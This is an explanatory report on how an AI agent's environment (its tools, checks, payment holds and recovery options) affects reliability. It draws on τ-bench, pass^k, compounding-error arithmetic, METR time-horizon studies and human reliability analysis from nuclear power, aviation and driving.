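# How the design of an AI agent's environment affects its reliability

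## What is an agent's environment, and what counts as reliable?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Agents act on real files, databases and services to write software, answer customers and keep records. How often an agent succeeds, and how much damage it does when it fails, depends partly on the model and partly on the agent's environment, which consists of what the agent can see, which operations it can call, which requests those operations reject, and whether anyone can reverse them. A company that deploys an agent often rents the model from another firm and cannot change it, but the company can nearly always change the environment.

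These ideas predate language-model agents. Psychologists were asking in the 1970s how surroundings determine what an animal can do, and researchers in automated planning had worked out how to rearrange a room for a robot before language models were handling tasks such as a shop's refunds.

### The agent loop

In that last case, a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model receives a block of text, called its context, which contains the shop's instructions, a list of the operations it can call, and the customer's message. The model cannot open the order database itself, so it outputs a request in a fixed format to look up order 4417. A program around the model runs the lookup and adds the result to the context: one kettle, $38, delivered nine days ago, paid by card. The program then calls the model again, and the model requests the policy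 on damaged goods. Once the policy is in the context, the model makes further requests to change the order's status to "refunded", send $38 to the customer's card through the payment service, and email the customer about the refund. The loop stops when the model produces a closing message with no further request.

One choice of action together with its result is a step. This refund takes five, and the whole sequence is a trajectory.

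The *model* in this example is only the part that turns text into more text. The program around it is the *harness*, which builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps track of state. A *tool* is an operation the agent can call, such as the order lookup or the payment. The *interface* is the form in which tools and their results reach the model. For example, a payment tool might take an order number, or a card and an amount. It might report a failed payment with a bare error code or a sentence explaining what went wrong. The *environment* is everything outside the model that the agent can observe or change: the database, the payment service, the customer's inbox, and the tools themselves.

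*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent similar to the refund agent. The agent works in a simulated shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and it has 15 tools and a written policy. It can read and change the database only through the tools. The tools enforce some of the shop's rules, so a call naming a payment method the customer does not have returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy, and the tools don't stop an agent from breaking them.

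Harnesses vary greatly in size. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, all but one made mainly for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, developers report scores for mini-SWE-agent in the same range as those for systems a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models and dates. On this reading, the large harnesses mostly add safety controls, error recovery and cost management, and success scores measure little of that.

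Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes that a harness needs, at minimum, a loop, a way for the model to perceive and change something outside itself, a way to manage what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. For the refund agent, that control could be a limit on the number of steps or a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment larger than the order.

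Many writers say "scaffold" where others say "harness", and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses both words for the same thing in its full title. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that runs them. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) found that this distinction soon breaks down, because a harness rebuilds the instructions and the tool list while the agent is running. From here on, "harness" covers both, but not the evaluation harness, which is a program that sets tasks for a finished agent and scores the answers.

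The border between harness and environment is also a matter of choice. Gertler and colleagues put tools in the harness and use "environment" for what is outside it, such as the code an agent is editing. This report has a different purpose, so it counts tools as part of the environment. The agent reaches the payment service only through the payment tool, and someone who wants fewer wrong payments can change either the tool or the service.

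### What an environment affords

The psychologist James Gibson invented the noun "affordance". His *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so no one can list the affordances of a room without knowing who will be in it. Gibson also wrote that people level ground and build stairs to change what the environment affords them.

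Don Norman, who brought the word "affordance" into design, came to use it more narrowly than Gibson. *Affordances and Design* explains that Gibson's affordances are relationships that exist whether or not anyone sees, knows of or wants them. Designers usually care instead about what Norman named perceived affordances, the actions that a user thinks are possible.

Both ideas matter for agents. A payment tool that accepts any amount lets an agent pay $3,800 for a $38 kettle, even if the tool's description never mentions this. But an agent cannot use a partial-refund tool that its context does not list. Models also act on affordances that do not exist. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, referred to a nonexistent user, product, order or item in about one call for every two tasks. The older GPT-3.5 did so in about two calls per task.

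As with Gibson's chairs, the usefulness of a feature of the environment depends on the agent. Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from agents working for a simulated airline with intricate rules on baggage and cancellations. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 11% to 10%, so the policy made little difference to the weaker model. Testing a change to an environment with one model therefore doesn't establish how it will affect another.

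### Choosing what to change

*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) treats the agent's way of deciding as fixed and lets an interested party make only limited changes to the agent's environment. Most AI research instead holds the task fixed and improves the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a website owner adds, removes and moves parts of a page, within a template, so that visitors contribute more.

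In that general version, the designer may want something the agent does not. *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) covers the case where the designer wants the agent to do well. The problem starts with an environment ε, a reward that measures the agent's performance, a list of permitted modifications, and a rule for which sequences of modifications are acceptable, for example no more than three. Write ε(Δ) for the environment after a sequence of modifications Δ, and V*(ε(Δ)) for the average reward that the best possible behaviour would earn there. The task is to find the acceptable Δ that makes V*(ε(Δ)) largest.

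Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a living room. Removing a chair may open a shortcut, but it may also open a corner where the robot gets stuck. If the robot tends to slip at some spot, a high-friction tile there lowers the chance that a sensible move ends in the wrong place, without making the robot any smarter. Across six kinds of planning problem, including this one, up to three modifications cut the agent's expected costs by 15% to 54% in instances small enough for a computer to find the best design exactly.

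The refund agent can be described in the same way. The shop could remove a tool, have the payment tool read the amount from the order instead of accepting a number from the model, or hold each payment for an hour before sending it. The shop is constrained by cost and by the need to keep paying refunds. Removing the payment tool would prevent the agent from making wrong payments, but it would also make the agent useless.

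The calculation does not carry over to language-model agents. Keren and her colleagues assume an agent that acts optimally and a designer who knows the probability of every outcome. Language-model agents are not optimal, and nobody can write down the probabilities, so the only way to value an environment is to run the agent in it many times. *Better Environments for Better AI* (Keren, 2023) says design is hard even under these assumptions, because the number of possible designs is very large and estimating the effect of a single change can take a lot of resources. Ten yes-or-no changes to the refund system give 1,024 possible environments, and testing each on 100 tasks, five times per task, would take more than half a million runs. In practice, designers use their judgement to pick a handful of changes to try, so it helps to know which kinds of change have worked elsewhere.

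The designer also has to decide what "performance" means. The search method in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) accepts any measure the designer supplies. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had a person make minor changes to an agent's surroundings to reduce the harm it did on the way to its goal, rather than to help it reach the goal more often.

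All of this concerns the environments where agents work. AI developers also build environments for training, where a model attempts tasks and its internal parameters are adjusted based on its score for each attempt. Training environments can be difficult on purpose. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang et al., 2018), for example, proposes a method for generating mazes that are deliberately challenging for the agent inside them. A shop has no reason to make its refund system challenging, because the model's parameters don't change while it works and a mistake costs a customer money.

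### Reliability and average success

Suppose the shop tests two refund agents and each succeeds on 80% of attempts. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the others, which are orders split across two cards. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| All five attempts at a task succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
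| At least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

The middle row shows pass^k, a measure that Yao and colleagues introduced. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the chance of success on one task is p, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. For Agent B, pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. For Agent A, it is 1 on four tasks in five and 0 on the fifth, which averages to 80%. Any agent with an average success rate of 80% has a pass^5 between these two extremes, but the shop can't determine where from the average alone.

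Pass@k, an older measure from code generation, ranks the two agents in the opposite order. It suits programming, where someone can generate five solutions, run the tests and keep one that passes. This makes it a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, because a shop can't pay out five and keep only the best one.

Pass^5 measures success on five attempts at the same task, not the chance of serving five different customers without an error. That chance is about 33% for both agents, because each new customer has an 80% chance of bringing a task that Agent A can do. Agent A's advantage is that it fails on the same kinds of task each time, so the shop can discover that split payments go wrong and send them to staff. Agent B could fail on any task, and a successful trial run on a particular kind of refund doesn't guarantee that the next one will succeed.

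To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, that gives 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the success rate of 6/8 would give 56%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

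In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had either always succeeded or always failed on each task, pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual result was between the two, so the model was dependable on some requests and erratic on others. GPT-4o is long out of date, but comparing these two numbers is still a useful way to assess newer models.

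Repeatability is only part of what engineers mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is behaving the same way on repeated attempts, so an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Robustness is continuing to work when conditions change, such as when someone renames a field in the order database or a customer writes "I want my money back" instead of "refund". Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts whether it succeeds. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks a rule and how little harm results when it does. Across 15 models released over about two years, the researchers found that reliability, measured on the first three dimensions, had improved far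 less than accuracy.

They deliberately kept safety out of that overall score because blending it with measures of consistency would make serious violations even harder to see. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a serious one counts 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 8% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, the same as an agent that does something serious, such as exposing a customer's personal data, in 2% of them. A shop manager would not regard those two agents as equivalent.

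A success rate can miss policy violations. In τ-bench, a run counts as a success if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the right information, even if the agent never got the confirmation the policy requires. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check full transcripts of these customer-service tasks for broken rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested. The severity of such an error depends a lot on whether anyone can undo it. The shop can correct an order's status in seconds, but it may never recover $3,800 sent to the wrong card.

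## Why do small errors ruin long tasks, and when do they not?

The refund for the cracked kettle took five steps. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, and all five must be right, it completes about 95% of such refunds. Suppose the shop also asks the agent to reconcile a month of payments, which takes 1,000 steps that must all be right. With the same 1% chance of error at each step, the agent will finish this job without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

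### How errors compound

Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and n the number of steps that must all be right. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − e. If errors at different steps are independent, it gets through all of them with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 1% and n = 1,000, this comes to about 0.004%.

Solving the formula for n gives the length of task that an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) writes this length as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step, or 1 − e. An agent with a 1% error rate has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 0.1%, the length rises to 693 steps, and at 0.01%, to 6,931. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long, though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and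 colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress in AI look slower than it is.

To finish 1,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 100,000 steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that needs more than a million correct moves. An agent with a 1% error rate would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. The researchers had several model calls vote on each move rather than waiting for a better model.

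### What checking adds

Suppose a check follows every step. It catches a share d of the errors, it never rejects a correct step, and the agent retries whatever it rejects. Each try then has three possible outcomes. It is right with probability 1 − e, wrong and missed with probability e(1 − d), or wrong and caught with probability ed. Only a caught error leads to another try, so the chance that the agent moves on with an error is

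e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

and the average number of tries per step is 1/(1 − ed).

With e = 1% and d = 99%, the remaining error is about 0.01% per step. Success on the 1,000-step job rises from 0.004% to about 90%, for about 1% more tries. (The checks have a cost too, since the shop has to run at least 1,000 of them.)

| Errors caught (d) | Error left per step | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
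| 0% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten sounds good, but the agent still fails almost two-thirds of the time.

In practice, d depends on the kind of error. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had agents work out the tax on 40 made-up sales, many of them across borders, and introduced faults. The agents coped with timeouts and an outage of a shared tool, but a single false record in the correct format reduced accuracy in every arrangement of agents that Santos tried. This was a small pilot with one family of models, but the contrast makes sense, because any harness can detect a timeout, while a false record that looks normal gets through unless something compares it with the facts.

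Checks can also reject correct work, but this mostly wastes time if the false alarms are random. Let f be the share of correct steps that the check rejects. The average number of tries per step becomes 1/[(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)], and the remaining error rate per step is e(1 − d) times that number. With f = 10%, and e and d as before, the agent needs about 12% more tries than without a check, and success over 1,000 steps falls from 90% to 89%.

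Consistent false alarms are much worse. If a check on order totals uses the wrong price, the agent's correct total fails every time, and the agent can pass only by submitting a wrong total that the check accepts. For that step, f and the error left after checking are both 100%.

The retry formula also assumes that a rejected attempt has no lasting effect. This is true of a failed lookup but not of a payment, because a check that runs after the payment can find the error but can't bring the money back.

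### Noticing an error before it becomes permanent

Many errors come to light only several steps later, so it helps to track whether, at each step, the agent is on course, off course but able to recover, or unable to recover. A refund agent that marks the wrong order as refunded is off course, but it can recover by correcting the status. If it has also sent $3,800 to a stranger's card and the stranger has spent the money, it can't recover. An agent also can't recover if it ends the run by reporting success without noticing its error, because it has no steps left in which to fix it.

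Suppose an agent has made an error. At each step, it has a chance r of noticing and repairing the error, and the error has a chance q of becoming permanent. The agent then repairs a share r/(r + q) of its errors. If noticing and repairing an error takes 5 steps on average, and an error takes 20 steps on average to become permanent, then r is 0.2, q is 0.05, and the agent repairs 80% of its errors. If repair takes 20 steps on average and errors become permanent after 5, it repairs only 20%.

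Even repairing 80% of errors before they become permanent is not enough for the 1,000-step job. At a 1% error rate, the agent makes about ten errors, and on average about two of them become permanent. Only about one run in seven avoids a permanent error. For 90% success, the average time until an error becomes permanent has to be roughly a hundred times the average time to notice and repair it. The margin has to be this large because both times vary, and a long job gives many chances for an error to become permanent before the agent repairs it.

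Errors are easier to catch in time when they become permanent only after a fixed delay. If the shop holds every payment for an hour and runs a check every ten minutes, each payment goes through several checks before the money leaves. An equally accurate nightly check would find most wrong payments after the money had left. The shop can therefore reduce permanent errors by finding mistakes sooner or holding payments longer, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

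### Does an agent have a half-life?

The compounding formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task. The largest body of evidence on whether it does comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. From each agent's success rate at different task lengths, they estimated its 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the horizon was 59 minutes.

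Ord (2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*) found that a simple model fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, which is called a constant hazard. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

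This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of 59 minutes would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates on the same tasks fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been about 6%. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord points out that combining people of different ability in one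 curve would also make it fall more slowly.

The half-life model was only a rough fit. It predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is about three times as long as its 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. Other researchers later fitted more flexible curves, and in 2026 Ord changed position. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on.

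Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this either. Each task has only one length, so a curve of success against length compares different tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. If the agent had a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks at every length (the easy ones) and 30 minutes on the other half (the hard ones), its overall success would be 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the one-hour figure would give 34% and 12% for the longer tasks. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but the overall curve makes it look less likely to fail as time passes, because almost all the successes at four hours come from easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

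Agents can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-4o's repeated attempts in τ-bench showed a similar pattern. Retrying can help on tasks with mixed results, but tasks that the agent always fails require a change to the model or its environment.

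METR runs each task several times, which let Zhao separate differences in failure rate between tasks from changes in failure rate during a task. Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task, and found signs that it rises for several of the strongest models. This reading depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested a version of this assumption with a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 calculations right in 87% of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% of 800 runs when the task continued to 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). When Zhao doubled the task from 48 steps to 96 for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, its accuracy on the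 shared steps fell by 32 percentage points.

Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, and its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. This suggests that it is useful to stop partway, verify the result and start afresh. But the tests used arithmetic problems and two fairly small models without tools, so they show that the assumption can fail but not how often it does for agents doing real work. It is not yet known whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays level during a task.

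### How long are the tasks that agents can finish now?

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long they would take a person. METR (2026) had just gone from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

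*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

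If an agent's 50% horizon is a working week, a constant hazard would put its 99% horizon at around 35 minutes. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, and METR does not report it because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A shop that wants to leave its refunds to an agent needs this number and would have to measure it on its own refunds.

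The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

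Time horizons may be much shorter on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on another index into METR's units, so the ratios are rough. Still, METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can test.

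Being able to test results also seems to help agents recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes far more often instead of repeating failed actions. The agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. METR's latest tests also included work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful.

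### Errors that lead to more errors

METR's tasks combine planning, knowledge and execution, so a failure could come from any of them. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

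Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate of 1% per turn would have left it at 86%. Accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but they also made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training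 models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another one.

Self-conditioning makes an early error do more harm than the compounding formula implies. It may also make retries worse if the harness leaves every failed attempt in the context. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the problem, while asking models to verify their own answers did not fully solve it.

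The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Most agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models Sinha and colleagues tested without reasoning. However, both of Zhao's models reasoned and still did worse on the same steps in a longer task, so reasoning does not make the error rate constant.

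### When the simple formula is wrong

*Correlated errors* can make the formula far too pessimistic. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of its 1,000-step jobs and gets 10% of steps wrong on the rest, perhaps because those involve a foreign currency. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of jobs instead of the 0.004% the formula predicts.

Correlation between the agent's errors and the check's errors has the opposite effect. If the agent misreads a clause in the refund policy and the same model checks its work against that clause, the check will probably approve the mistake. A check that catches 99% of errors overall may catch almost none of that kind. The success rates in the table above therefore apply only if missed errors are spread at random.

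The compounding formula can also be wrong when *steps differ in difficulty*. Imagine a job with 999 steps that the agent never gets wrong and one that it gets wrong half the time. The average error rate is 0.05%, so the formula predicts 61% success, but the true figure is 50%. That gap is modest, but the average also doesn't show which step causes the failures. Checking the 999 easy steps would achieve nothing, while a check that caught 99% of errors on the hard one would raise success from 50% to 99%.

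The same problem affects minutes as a measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten. A constant chance of failure per human minute can't be right across that whole range.

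Finally, *some tasks tolerate mistakes*. If an agent labels 1,000 product photos with a 1% error rate, it will make about ten errors. The chance of a perfect catalogue is 0.004%, but if the shop allows up to 15 wrong labels, the chance of an acceptable one is about 95%. METR doesn't count this kind of work as a long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Meyerson and colleagues accept that large real-world tasks may succeed despite a few errors, but point out that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any.

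The n in the formula is therefore the number of steps that must be right, which can be much smaller than the number of steps the agent takes. In the refund example, a lookup with a mistyped order number returns an error message and adds one step. The payment has to be right the first time, unless the shop has a way to stop it or get the money back.

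## Are skilled people reliable on their own, or do their surroundings help?

Drivers, pilots and surgeons carry out long chains of actions in which a mistake could kill someone, but fatal mistakes are rare. If this is because they make almost no mistakes, an AI agent would need a far lower error rate before it could do comparable work. If they make many mistakes but their surroundings reveal most of them or keep them from causing harm, a company can try to build similar surroundings for its agents.

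### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimated how rarely drivers make a fatal error. The United States has about one road death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. For airline pilots, Vance assumed 100 chances per flight to crash the plane and estimated about one fatal error per billion chances. The AI safety group Redwood Research, by contrast, had trained a text generator to avoid failures about 99.997% of the time, which is one failure in about 33,000 attempts. Vance thought this gap was the main reason self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of AI, since developers were testing models on their average performance and driving depends on how they perform in the worst case.

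Vance called these numbers rough, and the figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess. The most useful replies accepted the arithmetic but questioned what it measured. ArthurB objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. A driver who drifts towards the next lane, for example, can steer back. RedMan gave some credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles to make crashes rarer and less harmful, but didn't try to estimate how much. Bucky pointed out a selection effect. If people couldn't do these tasks reliably, the tasks wouldn't exist or would be less demanding.

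The first two replies imply that Vance's ratio combines how often drivers make mistakes with how often a mistake kills someone. If a driver makes a mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and one mistake in ten million is fatal, there is one death per ten billion decisions. The death rate is the same for a driver who makes a mistake once in a million decisions if one mistake in 10,000 is fatal. We therefore can't use road deaths alone to distinguish a careless driver on a very forgiving road from a careful driver on a harsher one.

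Another commenter, JBlack, thought the source of the reliability might not matter. If people are reliable only with certain training and procedures, and an AI can't use those, people are still the safer choice. This is a fair point for an employer who has to fill a job as it stands, but a weaker one for an employer who can redesign it. The commenter dadadarren added that people have shaped everyday jobs around human mistakes, so an AI that makes different mistakes would do badly in the same job even if it made no more mistakes than a person.

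### Driverless cars

Measured by injury crashes, a machine can now drive more reliably than people. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) that the company's cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

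The analysis covers too few miles for a useful comparison of fatal errors. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would on average cause less than one death over 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common, so they allow a clearer comparison, but of injuries rather than deaths.

A good average can also hide failures in situations where people expect a machine to act like a human. For example, a driverless car might reach a construction closure on a freeway, where highway patrol cars are holding back traffic, and try to drive around them. The police rely on a line of patrol cars to stop traffic because they are used to human drivers, nearly all of whom understand the signal. The car doesn't respond as they expect, which is the kind of mismatch that dadadarren described.

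A shop can't use Waymo's crash rate to estimate how often its refund agent will make a mistake, because Waymo's cars are not language-model agents. But it can test for a problem like the one in the closure example. The shop's staff may know that a note reading "see Maria first" on an order means they should wait, while an agent with a better average record might refund the order anyway. If a test shows this, the shop can send orders with notes to its staff and leave the other refunds to the agent.

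### Multiplying an error by the chance that nobody fixes it

Safety engineers have long treated making an error and failing to fix it as separate events. Alan Swain introduced the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962. He and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories first used it on the assembly of nuclear weapons and later adapted it to nuclear power plants. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives typical error probabilities of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a single skilled action. Most such errors never hurt anyone.

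Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, set out the method step by step. An analyst divides a job into small actions and gives each one a basic error probability. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for working conditions such as stress, and for the influence of one action on another. Finally, the analyst accounts for the chance that someone recovers from the error in time. In the simplest case,

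probability of failure = probability of error × probability of no recovery

Suppose an operator has a 0.3% chance of leaving a valve closed, and a colleague who inspects the valve misses the problem one time in ten. The chance that the valve stays closed is then 0.03%. With the inspection, the plant's staff fail at this task a tenth as often, although the operator makes just as many mistakes as before. The retry formula for agents is similar, but it also counts the new errors an agent can make when it tries again.

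The tenfold improvement requires the colleague to check independently. A colleague who trusts the operator may glance at the valve and see what they expect. For two actions that depend heavily on each other, THERP replaces the colleague's chance of a miss, N, with (1 + N)/2. A 10% chance of a miss becomes 55%, and the chance that the valve stays closed rises to about 0.17%. The inspection then reduces the chance of failure by less than half. Models that check their own work have the same weakness, but THERP's adjustment describes people, and there is no reason to expect the same number to fit models.

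The basic error probabilities are uncertain. Bell and Swain explain that researchers extrapolated most of them from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the ranges around them are based on judgement. The probabilities also apply only to qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working without unusual stress, in a control room with adequate light and a tolerable noise level, at a plant with about average administrative controls. So even the starting figure in THERP, before any recovery, is for a skilled person in a decent workplace, and THERP gives no error rate for a skilled person alone.

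### Errors on ordinary flights

Accident statistics leave out errors that cause no accident, so someone has to watch people work to count them. Airlines began doing this in the 1990s through the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record the crew's errors and what happens next. Airlines promise that pilots will face no consequences for what is observed, because otherwise the pilots would fly more carefully than usual. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, explain the premise that crews make errors every day and that how they manage those errors matters more than that they make them.

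Merritt and Klinect's *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006) summarised 4,532 of these flights at 25 airlines. The observers recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight, and about 80% of flights had at least one. In an earlier set of 1,310 flights by US airlines, described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005), 64% of flights had errors. Vance counted about 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic and only a handful of fatal crashes. At three errors per flight, that would be about 120 million errors a year, or tens of millions for each fatal crash. Many of the recorded errors were minor, such as leaving out a routine callout, but crashes were clearly not rare because crews flew without mistakes.

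About a quarter of the errors in Merritt and Klinect's data led to another error or put the aircraft in what LOSA calls an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or an unstable approach to the runway.

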